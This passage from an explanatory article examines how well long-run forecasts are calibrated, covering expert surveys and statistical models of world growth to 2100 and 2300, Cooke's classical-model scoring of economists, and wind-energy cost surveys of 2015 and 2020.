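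A smaller problem is whether a normal curve fits the experts' answers. According to the slides, all but two of the experts' distributions were approximately normal, but the significance test they report, taken at face value, rejects normality for nine of the 11 experts and for the combined distribution. The test can't establish whether the distributions are normal, because five percentiles chosen by a person are not a random sample. The curve's shape matters most beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles, where no economist gave an answer. A normal curve with the published numbers has a 1st percentile of −0.5% a year, and anyone who uses that figure is relying on the curve alone.

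### A forecast built from slow waves

Christensen and colleagues compared the survey with a forecast made using a "low-frequency" method, which Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson developed for long-run averages. The method keeps the slow movements in past growth, such as a rise or fall that lasts for decades, and discards the fast ones. Short ups and downs, such as a two-year recession, mostly cancel out over a century, so they reveal much less about average growth.

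The forecaster first averages the yearly growth figures, then describes how growth moved around that average using a few cosine waves, which are smooth curves that rise and fall at a fixed pace. The slowest wave completes half a cycle over the record, the next completes one cycle, the next one and a half, and so on. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses eight waves for 48 years of data, with cycles of 12 to 96 years. This reduces the 48 yearly figures to one average and eight wave heights. Tall waves mean that growth has stayed above or below its average for long stretches.

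The forecaster then needs an assumption about how past movements carry into the future. One possibility is that shocks fade and growth keeps returning to a fixed underlying rate. The forecast is then centred on the historical average, and its error has this variance:

variance = ω² × (1/h + 1/T)

h is the number of years in the forecast, T is the number of years in the record, and ω measures how strongly growth varies at slow speeds. The wave heights are used to estimate ω. If years are independent, ω is the standard deviation of a single year, and if bad years cluster, it is larger. The 1/h term reflects chance variation in the coming years, and the 1/T term reflects error in estimating the underlying rate from a limited record. With 110 years of data, a 90-year forecast and an ω of 3 points, the standard deviation is 3 × √(1/90 + 1/110), or 0.43 points.

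At the other extreme, if every shock to the growth rate lasts forever, the underlying rate drifts and the same wave heights imply a much wider forecast.

A century of data often can't show how persistent shocks are, so Müller and Watson's most flexible version combines eight degrees of persistence, from shocks that partly reverse themselves to shocks that never fade. All eight start with equal weight, and those that fit the past better gain weight. The final forecast is a weighted average of the eight distributions. Each distribution has fatter tails than a normal curve because the variance is hard to estimate from so few waves.

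### What the agreement is worth

Christensen and colleagues found with both methods that growth is much more uncertain than climate studies had assumed. The economists' wide ranges have some basis in history, because past growth did change by amounts of this order for decades at a time. In the slides' historical data, world growth averaged about 1.5% a year in each of the first two quarters of the twentieth century, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the last.

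But the two forecasts are far from independent. The team showed the experts charts of growth from 1900 to 2000 in the survey, and the statistical forecast is also based on the historical record. An economist who read an average and a spread off the charts would produce a forecast similar to the model's without adding any information. The four quarter-century figures average 2.2%, very close to the interim survey's 2.3%.

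Both forecasts could be wrong in the same direction if the last century is a poor guide to this one. Robert Gordon, an economist cited in the slides, has argued that inventions such as electricity gave growth a boost that nobody can repeat. Other economists expect new technologies to speed growth up. The reason given in the slides for surveying experts is that productivity growth has no stable long-run pattern, so simulations from historical data may not be informative enough. That is a reasonable argument for a survey, but it also means that agreement with a historical simulation is weaker evidence that the survey is right.

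Granger Morgan, who has worked for decades on obtaining probability judgements from experts, called the paper an important step forward in a commentary in the same journal. He wrote that climate scientists had led the way in describing uncertainty with probability distributions, while people in health risk assessment and energy forecasting had been slower to do so. Morgan was praising the paper for publishing a distribution, but that distribution may still be too wide or too narrow. Lunsford and West point out that Christensen and colleagues did not evaluate either of their measures of uncertainty.

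Müller, Stock and Watson later modelled 113 countries together, using each country's record to help forecast growth in the others. Their intervals are narrower than those from single-country models, but still very wide for growth over the next 100 years.

Researchers at Resources for the Future, a Washington institute that also surveyed growth experts, then used this model to project incomes up to 300 years ahead. In an appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, they judged some of the incomes in its extreme tails, such as those below the 1st percentile or above the 99th, to be implausibly small or large, and set limits based on historical extremes. Christensen and colleagues had used a model to check human judgement, but such models are hard to treat as a neutral standard given that these researchers used their own judgement to correct one.

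### Testing the statistical forecasts

Lunsford and West ran the missing test using about 150 years of data on ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, most of them rich and Western, for a total of 136 series. For GDP per person, they started with only the data from 1871 to 1918 and forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They compared each forecast with what happened, then moved forward one year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out in 2020.

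They did this with six models and counted how often the actual average fell inside the 68% interval, which for a normal distribution covers about one standard deviation either side of the mean. They did not use 90% intervals because misses would be too rare to count reliably in so short a record.

The table shows the median coverage for four of the models. The ideal coverage is 68%. The temporary-shock group contains stock returns and growth in GDP per person, productivity, prices, money and population. The lasting-shock group contains interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of GDP invested.

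| Model | Temporary shocks: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Lasting shocks: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Part of each shock carries over to the next year | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Flexible low-frequency mixture | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
| Random walk (shocks never fade) | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

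For series such as GDP growth, the carry-over model and the flexible mixture did well at 10 and 25 years. This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast the spread of a long-run average sensibly, and a very simple model is enough. In the carry-over model, the correlation between GDP growth in neighbouring years was typically only 0.24, which makes a ten-year interval about a quarter wider than it would be if years were independent. Lunsford and West found that at ten years even the independent-years model did about as well as its rivals for GDP growth, productivity growth and stock returns. The independent-years model's poor median in the table comes from more persistent series such as inflation and population growth.

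In an earlier version of *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West found that median coverage for GDP growth was close to 68% with several models, but that coverage varied widely between countries. In the later study, across all the series with temporary shocks, a quarter of the carry-over model's coverage rates at 25 years were below 53% and another quarter were above 78%.

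Lunsford and West describe no model as well calibrated at 50 years. For series with temporary shocks, the middle half of the flexible mixture's coverage rates ran from 32% to 81%. Part of this scatter comes from the test itself, because each country supplies 53 half-century forecasts of GDP growth but at most two of them cover separate periods. Two independent 68% intervals from a perfect forecaster would contain both outcomes 46% of the time, exactly one 44% of the time and neither 10% of the time, so even perfect forecasts would produce widely scattered coverage.

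Median coverage fell from 73% to 67% to 58% for the flexible mixture and fell faster for the carry-over model, which suggests that both models' intervals become too narrow as the horizon lengthens. This decline is harder to dismiss, but the evidence is still limited because the countries shared a depression, a world war and a postwar boom.

A wrong assumption about persistence makes intervals too narrow or too wide at any horizon. If a forecaster had assumed that years were independent, the intervals for interest rates and similar series would have contained only 13% of the ten-year averages. Assuming a random walk for GDP growth and similar series would have captured nearly all of them, but the intervals would typically have been 6.6 times as long as under independence at ten years and 24 times as long at 50. Müller and Watson designed the flexible mixture so that users wouldn't have to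 choose, but its ten-year coverage was only 56% for series with lasting shocks, so users still have to judge what kind of series they have.

Lunsford and West also checked whether the better-calibrated models had achieved their coverage through needlessly long intervals. They used the Winkler score, a rescaled sum of the pinball penalties for the two limits. For a 68% interval, it equals the interval's length plus 6.25 points for every percentage point by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

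For series with temporary shocks, the carry-over model's typical score was within 1% of the independent-years model's at every horizon. Its intervals were about 40% longer at ten years, but smaller penalties roughly offset the extra length. The carry-over model is still the better choice for forecasters who want well-calibrated probabilities, but the two models differ much less in overall usefulness than their coverage of 70% and 50% would suggest.

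The test somewhat favors the models, because Lunsford and West used today's revised statistics, which are better than those a forecaster would have had in 1950. It also covers much less than Christensen and colleagues needed. Their horizon is 90 years, their survey includes poor countries as well as rich ones, and the 10th and 90th percentiles a planner might take from it lie outside the 68% intervals. More research can't close the gap soon, because once 48 years are set aside for estimation, a 150-year record has room for only one separate 90-year outcome per country.

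### The record of ten-year forecasts

Some of economists' long-run growth forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. In the first quarter of every year since 1992, respondents to the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters have predicted average US growth over the next ten years, each giving a single percentage. Outcomes are now known for the 25 surveys from 1992 to 2016, but their ten-year periods overlap and contain only three separate decades.

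US growth averaged roughly 3.5% a year from 1992 to 2001, a little under 2% from 2002 to 2011 and a little over 2% from 2012 to 2021. A constant forecast of 2.5% would have been about a percentage point too low for the first decade, more than half a point too high for the second and close for the third. Errors of this size are therefore normal for a sensible ten-year forecast, even in a large and fairly stable economy.

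In *Individual forecaster perceptions of the persistence of shocks to GDP*, Clements (2022) used the survey's ten-year answers to study whether forecasters expect recessions to do lasting damage. About half seemed to believe that shocks have no permanent effect, but he showed that small samples and people answering in different years could explain the apparent differences between forecasters. He could not statistically reject the hypothesis that forecasters' long-run views at any one time are interchangeable. If they are, the gaps between their answers are a poor measure of how uncertain the next decade is.

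Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters around the world, publishes average growth forecasts for 6 to 10 years ahead. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) covers these forecasts from 1998 to 2018 for 38 countries that produce about 90% of the world's output. In 2010, forecasters expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2020. By 2018 they had cut the long-term forecast to 2.5%. The average downgrade across countries was larger, at 1.4 percentage points.

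These downgrades are changes of mind and not measured errors. The world economy actually shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic, but one such year is a poor test of a long-run forecast. Still, a fall of 0.8 points in eight years is large next to the standard deviation of 1.1 points that Christensen and colleagues found for the average to 2100. Anyone who had put the uncertainty about the world's underlying growth rate at a few tenths of a point in 2010 would have had trouble explaining it. (The comparison is loose, because the Consensus figures are for total growth and the survey's are for growth per person.)

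Growth forecasts in general have tended to be optimistic. From 1990 to 2012, growth fell short of official projections more often than it exceeded them, and the projections exceeded a simple extrapolation of past growth by more at longer horizons. Across 89 countries, forecasts have also tended to be too extreme, with unusually high ones turning out too high and unusually low ones too low, and this problem gets worse at longer horizons. Forecasters also revise their longer-range forecasts by more than the news justifies, so part of the 0.8-point downgrade may have been an overreaction.

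Nearly all of this evidence concerns single numbers, so it tests the centre of the forecasts and not the spread. The Survey of Professional Forecasters makes it possible to test the spread over shorter periods, because it asks respondents for the probabilities of various rates of growth and inflation. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes an analysis of these answers from 1982 to 2022 by Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed. He found that overconfidence increases with the horizon, which is consistent with people underestimating how much the economy can change over long periods. These probabilities don't concern ten-year averages, and extending the finding to 90 years is speculative, but it is a reason to suspect that an untested 90-year range is too narrow rather than too wide.

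### What growth since 2010 can reveal

Fifteen of the 90 years covered by the survey's forecasts had passed by the end of 2025. The economists had already seen about the first four when the team presented its interim results, so even those 15 years are not a clean test of the forecasts.

The first 15 years have little effect on the 90-year average. If growth had run a full point below the survey's median for all 15 years and then returned to 2.1%, the average would end up only 0.17 points lower. Early results can more easily make the extreme individual forecasts look unlikely. If growth had averaged 2% so far, it would have to average 4.8% a year over the remaining 75 years to match the forecast of the expert who expected 4.3%.

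The early years could provide more evidence about the underlying growth rate, if that rate is stable. Suppose two forecasts for the 90-year average have the same centre, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other 1.1, and growth in the first 15 years lands exactly on that centre. If yearly growth varies as much as it did in the twentieth century, this result favours the narrower forecast by only about 1.6 to 1. If it varies only as much as it did in the calmer last 25 years of that century, the ratio rises to about 2 to 1. A result two points away from the centre would be much stronger evidence against the narrower forecast.

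In 2050, researchers will be able to compare the shorter forecasts, for 2010–2050, with six outcomes. These outcomes overlap, because the world figure includes all the others, the United States belongs to the high-income group, and China was in the middle-income group when the team drew up the survey. Growth in the three income groups also tends to slow at the same time, so the outcomes will provide closer to one or two independent tests than six.

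## Growth experts scored on questions with known answers

Christensen and colleagues asked no seed questions in their 2018 growth survey, so they couldn't tell which economists judged their own uncertainty well. Resources for the Future included seed questions in its Economic Growth Survey of 2019–2020. The institute needed income projections out to 2300 to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US National Academies had recommended in 2017 that such projections combine statistical models with formally collected expert judgement.

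Ten economists took part, all recommended by their peers: Robert Gordon, Chad Jones, Daron Acemoglu, Lant Pritchett, Melissa Dell, Pietro Peretto, Erik Brynjolfsson, Dominique van der Mensbrugghe, Mun Ho and Jean Chateau. *The Social Cost of Carbon* names them in its appendix but doesn't reveal who gave which answer. Each spent about two hours on a video call with the team, answering seed questions and then forecasting income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

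The economists gave 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentile forecasts for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The team asked for income levels but supplied a spreadsheet that converted average growth rates into levels, so each answer was also a percentile forecast of a long-run average growth rate. The economists saw a century of past data and could consult other sources.

### What the seed questions asked

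Three of the eleven seed questions asked for average growth between 1980 and 2017 in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and three more asked how much yearly growth in those places varied around its average. One asked for the average error of the US Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts. The other four covered low-income and high-income countries separately, asking what it cost to start a business in 2018 and how long it took to enforce a contract.

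For each quantity, the economists gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile without looking anything up. The team did give them some background, for example that world growth had averaged 2.86% a year and that the budget office's shorter forecasts had missed by 1.08 points on average. The economists had also just answered four similar practice questions, including two on growth in Saudi Arabia, and seen the correct answers.

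Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict performance in the expert's own field. Seeds should be close to the quantities the study is about. They describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which the seeds were fish catches, angling days and similar figures for 2006, which official reports had yet to publish. The main questions included the same quantities for 2025. The growth survey's seeds are further from their target. Its questions on past growth are reasonably close, but the time needed to enforce a contract in a poor country has little to do with income in rich countries in 2300.

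### How the classical model scores an expert

Roger Cooke's classical model treats an expert as a statistical hypothesis. The three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bands, and the true values should fall into those bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The statistical accuracy score measures how compatible the actual counts are with those proportions. It starts from this sum over the four bands:

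statistic = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected)

An empty band adds zero. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance, so higher scores are better.

Suppose an expert answers eleven seed questions. Two true values fall below the expert's 5th percentile, four in the lower middle band, three in the upper middle band, and two above the 95th percentile.

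| Band | Expected | Observed | Observed × ln(observed / expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.55 | 2 | 2.58 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.95 | 4 | −0.85 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.95 | 3 | −1.50 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.55 | 2 | 2.58 |

The last column adds up to 2.81, so the statistic is 5.62 and the p-value is about 0.13, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst chooses a background range wide enough to hold every expert's answers and the true value, and measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over that range:

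information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

Here p is a band's probability and r is the share of the background range the band covers. If the background runs from 0% to 10% and an expert gives 4%, 5% and 6%, the bands cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of it, and the score is 1.15. An expert who gives 3%, 5% and 7% scores 0.55.

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times average information, and experts below the cut-off get no weight. The panel's forecast is a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions, a form of probability pooling. In most panels, accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands but information scores differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for very poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

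### What a pass is worth

The expert in the example gave 90% ranges that missed four of eleven answers. If the ranges were well calibrated, four or more misses would occur only about 2% of the time, yet the expert passed with a score of 0.13.

The two figures differ because the chi-square score tests the whole pattern, not just the number of misses, so it can detect other faults. For example, an expert whose ranges held all eleven answers, with ten of them above the median, would score 0.01 and fail. But a test for several faults is less sensitive to any one of them, and experts' usual fault is overprecision.

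The table shows how often different experts would pass with eleven independent seed questions, assuming their medians are sound and their misses are equally likely on either side.

| Share of answers the expert's 90% ranges hold in the long run | Chance of scoring above 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 20% |

An expert whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of answers will therefore pass two times in three. A pass favours good calibration over this degree of overprecision by only about 1.5 to 1, while a failure favours overprecision by about 10 to 1. So the test identifies very poor experts well, but a pass does little to confirm that an expert is good.

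Treating these seeds as independent is also generous. An economist who underestimates how erratic growth is in poorer regions could miss all three questions on variability for that same reason, so the eleven seeds may provide less evidence than eleven independent questions would.

Colson and Cooke say that the p-value measures fit and is not meant for accepting or rejecting experts. That is a fair defence of using it to rank experts, but the growth survey used the 5% cut-off to decide whose forecasts would count. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* that the chi-square approximation is poor with so few questions. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would score 0.40 on average, whereas an exact p-value would average 0.50.

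### How the economists scored

One of the ten economists opted out of the scoring, and six of the other nine scored above 0.05. Only a few patterns of eleven answers can produce any given score, so the number of misses in the last column can be worked out from the published figures.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight | Answers outside the 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
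| 1 | 0.706 | 0.67 | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.83 | 21% | 3 |
| 6 | 0.327 | 1.13 | 23% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 1.09 | 15% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.66 | 8% | 0 |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.29 | 3% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.09 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0 | 3 or 5 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.73 | 0 | 5 or 7 |

This is a strong result by the standards of the field. The appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon* compares it with the 49 studies described earlier, in which 75% of the experts failed at the 5% level. If each of the nine economists had a 25% chance of passing, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 1%. That figure overstates the evidence, because all nine answered the same questions and an easy set would have helped everyone. The practice questions may also have helped, since they closely resembled the seeds.

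Even so, the nine economists' 90% ranges missed between 23 and 27 of 99 answers, so they contained only about three-quarters of the true values. The six who passed the test did better, with 10 misses out of 66, but partly because they were selected for their scores on it.

The weighted panel had a statistical accuracy of 0.49, against 0.37 for a panel with equal weights. Working backwards from the scores again, both panels' 90% ranges contained all eleven answers. The scores differ because one answer fell on different sides of the two panels' medians, which split the answers five to six for the weighted panel and four to seven for the equal-weight panel. A well-calibrated panel's 90% ranges would contain all eleven answers about 31% of the time, so this result can't show whether the pooled ranges were about right or too wide.

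Weighting made more difference to the width of the ranges. The weighted panel's information score was 0.46. The equal-weight panel's was 0.27, lower than any individual expert's, so its ranges were probably a quarter to a third wider than the weighted panel's. In the Great Lakes study, where the two scores were 0.42 and 0.28, the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider.

When the team picked the cut-off that gave the panel the best combined score, expert 1 received all the weight. But the team preferred the 5% cut-off because the resulting panel hardly changed when they removed any one expert or seed question.

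Little evidence supports the differences in weight among the six experts who passed. The appendix says that the difference between a statistical accuracy of 0.4 and one of 0.5 isn't important, but the weights are still proportional to the scores. Expert 1 missed one answer and expert 2 missed three, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

The team tested for luck by shuffling the answers among the economists 1,000 times and scoring the shuffled panels. It concludes that chance doesn't explain the differences between experts. The real economists' ranges did differ in width more than chance would explain, but the appendix's table only weakly supports the conclusion for accuracy in this panel. The worst real accuracy score was lower than the worst shuffled score in 91% of cases, short of the 95% that the team treats as significant, although the accompanying text says it was lower in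 all 1,000. The spread of accuracy scores was unremarkable.

Choosing experts by reputation would have been a poor substitute for scoring them. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication record but not performance. In the Great Lakes study, nine well-qualified specialists had accuracy scores ranging from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, and only two of them received any weight.

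### Whether the weights work on new questions

A weighting scheme fitted to a set of seed questions will tend to score well on those same questions. Rongen and colleagues report that, across the 49 studies, equal-weight panels had an average statistical accuracy of 0.32 and panels with optimised weights had 0.55. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only a little over 0.4 with the usual number of seed questions, so part of the optimised panels' lead must come from fitting the weights to the answers.

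Researchers can rarely apply the obvious remedy, which is to score the panel on the quantities it was set up to forecast. They later obtained true values for the main questions in only two of the 45 studies in Cooke's first database, and had none for the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that Colson and Cooke analyse. The argument has therefore been about cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

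In 2008, Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights keep their advantage on questions not used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and scored the panel on the removed question. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the panel is scored on that question.

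The worked example shows the bias. The expert with four misses in eleven scores 0.13. Removing one of the misses raises the score on the remaining ten to 0.31, while removing one of the hits lowers it to 0.10 or less. The accuracy score behind each of the expert's wrong answers is therefore at least three times the score behind each right one.

Other researchers held back larger groups of seeds, and one team tried every possible way of dividing them. This reduces the bias, but it can leave too few seeds to tell good experts from bad ones, or too few held back to tell which panel did better. Colson and Cooke developed a summary measure that balances these two problems. By that measure, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times.

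This is decent evidence that performance weights are better overall, but the measure combines accuracy and information, and the gain seems to be mostly in information. Rongen and colleagues conclude from cross-validation that performance weights increase informativeness without reducing statistical accuracy. Cooke, who invented the method, co-wrote both papers, so the main replies to Clemen come from him and his collaborators.

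The dispute matters less than it may seem for judging whether a panel's implied variance is right. Both sides compare two ways of pooling probabilities, and equal weights usually give acceptable calibration with wider ranges. In the 33 studies, the lowest accuracy score for an equal-weight panel was 0.04. In Resources for the Future's 2021 emissions survey, the equal-weight panel scored 0.64 and the weighted panel 0.62. Seed questions are more useful for identifying overprecise experts than for fine-tuning the other experts' weights.

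### The forecast to 2300

Most of the economists expected slower long-term growth than in the past hundred years. For average growth from 2020 to 2300, the weighted panel's 1st percentile was −0.6% a year and its 99th was 4.4%. Over those 280 years, the lower rate would cut income per person to about a fifth of its 2020 level, and the higher rate would multiply it by about 170,000.

Asked what might cause very low growth, the economists most often named climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and health crises. For very high growth, they most often named rapid technological progress. Some of the widest ranges came from economists who allowed for events that have never happened, or have never happened in full.

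The team left one economist's answers out of the final results because that person's percentiles allowed for events that would end civilisation. *The Social Cost of Carbon* explains that such events were outside the survey's scope, didn't fit the assumptions of US policy analysis and distorted the combined distribution.

Excluding collapse is defensible when calculating climate damages, since the calculation has little meaning if there is no economy left to damage. But if collapse were included, a single expert in an equal-weight pool of ten who gave it a probability above 10% would be enough to put the panel's 1st percentile inside the collapse. The published −0.6% is therefore conditional on civilisation surviving, and doesn't reflect the full uncertainty about the next three centuries.

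The panel covered only the OECD as a whole, but the cost estimate needed incomes for individual countries, so the team used the 113-country model by Müller, Stock and Watson mentioned earlier. It describes each country's income as a frontier shared by the developed economies plus that country's own gap from the frontier, and it groups countries whose gaps tend to move together. The model uses incomes from 1900 to 2017 to generate 2,000 equally likely income paths to 2300.

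The economists' combined ranges were narrower than the model's in all four forecast years, and their medians were lower. The team merged the two sets of forecasts by giving the panel no weight in 2030, a steadily rising weight after that (about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100), and full weight from 2200 onwards.

The team then kept the model's paths but changed their probabilities. Suppose 160 of the 2,000 paths, or 8%, have average growth below the merged forecast's 5th percentile. Their combined probability must now be 5%, so each path's probability falls from 0.05% to about 0.03%. A computer repeats this adjustment for each forecast year until the probabilities match the merged forecast in every year. The method preserves the links between countries, but it can't add futures missing from the model's paths.

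The panel also helped set the limits on extreme incomes described earlier. For each horizon, the team used either the most extreme growth in the historical record or the panel's 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles (−0.88% and 5.1%), whichever was less restrictive. Applying these limits changed less than 1% of the values in each tail.

### Seeds about the past and forecasts about centuries

The National Academies recommended giving experts more weight at longer horizons because historical data are unlikely to capture everything that could happen over centuries. Some caution about statistical models is reasonable, since Lunsford and West found that the models' intervals contained too few outcomes at 50 years. But the expert panel gets full weight from 2200 onwards, where the seed questions provide the least support for relying on it.

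The seed questions mostly test how well economists can judge the accuracy of their own memory and estimates of facts about the recent past. An economist who is unsure how fast South Asia grew can reason from known figures for India. Uncertainty about 2300 comes mainly from not knowing whether the forces that drove past growth will continue, and none of the eleven questions tests that. Even the question about the budget office's forecasts covers only five years.

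Good scores are still useful evidence, because economists who give sensible ranges for regional growth over 38 years have at least shown that they can express their uncertainty as percentiles. No one has shown how far that skill carries over from decades to centuries, and the outcomes that could settle the question won't be known for generations.

The economists gave only 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the seed questions, so their 1st and 99th percentiles weren't tested. Eleven questions would have been too few to test them well anyway, because only about one answer in a hundred should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 1st percentile. The −0.6% and 4.4% figures therefore rest on the economists' judgement and on the curves that the team fitted to their answers.

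Seed questions with longer horizons would be closer to the real task. For example, a survey team could show economists an unnamed country's income up to 1900 and ask for percentiles of its average growth over the next 50 or 100 years. Economists might recognise some of the countries, and all of them know how the twentieth century turned out, so they would probably look better calibrated than a forecaster in 1900 would have been. Poor results despite these advantages would be informative.

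## Energy experts' forecasts of technology costs

Forecasts of energy costs can be checked much sooner than forecasts of growth to 2300. Researchers have collected energy experts' percentile forecasts of future costs since at least 2007, and some of the target years have now passed.

### From a cost to a yearly rate

A forecast of a technology's cost in ten years is also a forecast of a long-run average, namely the average yearly rate at which the cost will change. Suppose the cost is 100 today and an expert gives 50, 65 and 90 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the cost in ten years. The formula for the average yearly decline is:

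decline = 1 − (future cost / cost today)^(1/years)

The 10th percentile of cost implies an average decline of 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7% a year, the median implies 4.2%, and the 90th percentile implies 1.0%. A lower cost means a faster decline, so the expert sees a 10% chance that the cost will fall by more than 6.7% a year on average.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two costs is the sum of ten yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, so dividing it by ten gives exactly their mean. The logarithm of 90/50 is 0.59, and dividing by 2.65 gives an implied standard deviation of 0.22 for the logarithm of the final cost. The standard deviation of the average yearly change is a tenth of that, or about 2.2 percentage points. If years were independent and the underlying rate were known, the standard deviation for single years would have to be √10 times as large, or 7 points.

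The conversion also depends on today's cost, which can be uncertain. If the technology actually costs 90 today, the example overstates all three annual declines by about one percentage point. Over a five-year horizon, the same mistake would overstate them by about two percentage points.

### The wind survey of 2015

Ryan Wiser of Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, has led two unusually large surveys of wind experts. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports the answers that 163 specialists gave in 2015 about the levelised cost of energy. This is the price per megawatt-hour that a project must earn over its life to cover its costs and pay its investors.

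The respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts for onshore wind, offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, and floating turbines in 2020, 2030 and 2050. The team asked about the typical project in each year, so the percentiles should reflect uncertainty about the whole industry rather than differences between windy and calm sites.

The table compares the median respondent's answers with those from a second survey in 2020. The ranges span the three kinds of wind power. The invitation counts come from *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides on the second survey.

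| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts invited | 482 | 645 |
| Experts who answered | 163 | 140 |
| Starting year for costs | 2014 | 2019 |
| Median fall in cost after 16 years | 24–30% | 17–35% |
| Fall with a 10% chance of being exceeded, after 16 years | over 40% | 38–53% |
| Median fall in cost by 2050 | 35–41% | 37–49% |
| Fall with a 10% chance of being exceeded, by 2050 | over 50% | 54–64% |

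At the other end, the 90th percentiles in the first survey allowed for modest reductions or none, according to Berkeley Lab.

Costs then fell much faster than the experts had expected. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compare the forecasts with several published estimates of actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019, onshore costs fell by 28% to 36% and offshore costs by 28% to 49%, depending on the estimate. Both declines were larger than even the median expert's low-cost percentile implied. Onshore costs fell by 6.4% to 8.5% a year, while the median forecasts for 2030 had implied about 2% a year and the low-cost percentiles a little over 3%.

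However many experts answered, they were forecasting only two outcomes, onshore and offshore costs. For a calibrated group, both would fall below the 10th percentiles 1% of the time if the two costs were independent, and up to 10% of the time if they always moved together. They are certainly related, since cheap steel and low interest rates reduce both.

The forecasts for 2030 may still prove more accurate. If onshore wind costs the same in 2030 as it did in 2019, its cost will have fallen by an average of 2.0% to 2.8% a year since 2014, which is within the experts' range. An average over five years varies more than one over 16, and Wiser and colleagues say it may be too early to judge forecasts that run to 2050.

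### How the experts' error arose, and how they revised

The team had told respondents to ignore interest rates and the prices of materials, and both then fell. Wiser and colleagues estimate that these falls explain only a small part of the gap, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. They also point to the industrialisation of offshore foundations and installation, and to auctions, which replaced fixed payments in many countries and pressed developers to bid low.

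Turbines also grew faster than expected. The experts had named turbine size as the most important source of savings. They expected a typical North American onshore turbine to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030, and a typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 to 11. By 2019, these turbines had reached 2.5 and 7.0 megawatts, nearly half of the expected growth in less than a third of the time. That is about one and a half times the expected pace, but onshore costs fell at three or four times the expected pace, so turbine size can't fully explain the faster fall in costs.

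A hand-picked group of leading experts made more accurate forecasts for offshore wind, as did people with broad knowledge of the industry for onshore wind. The more accurate experts had also left a wider gap between their low-cost and median estimates. But costs fell so far that anyone with a very low 10th percentile would have scored well, and the same wide estimates might have looked like poor judgement if costs had barely changed. The result therefore does not show that people who admit more uncertainty forecast better.

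Experts forecast much lower costs in the 2020 survey than in the 2015 survey. Their median forecasts for 2050 were 43% lower for onshore wind and 54% lower for fixed offshore turbines, and the slides show almost no overlap between the middle halves of the two sets of answers. But experts expected costs to fall from the new, lower starting point by roughly the same percentage as before, in the low-cost and high-cost percentiles as well as the median.

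So the ranges hardly widened in percentage terms, although the first survey had just missed on the low side for both technologies with an observed cost. The finance chiefs widened theirs by a couple of points after a miss. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of the 2020 respondents were new and had no earlier miss to learn from. Wiser and colleagues warn that the new ranges may still understate the uncertainty.

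The researchers did fix one fault in the questionnaire. In 2015 they supplied a default figure for the 2014 cost, and about 80% of respondents kept it. A supplied figure can pull people's answers towards it, so in 2020 they made everyone estimate the starting cost themselves.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

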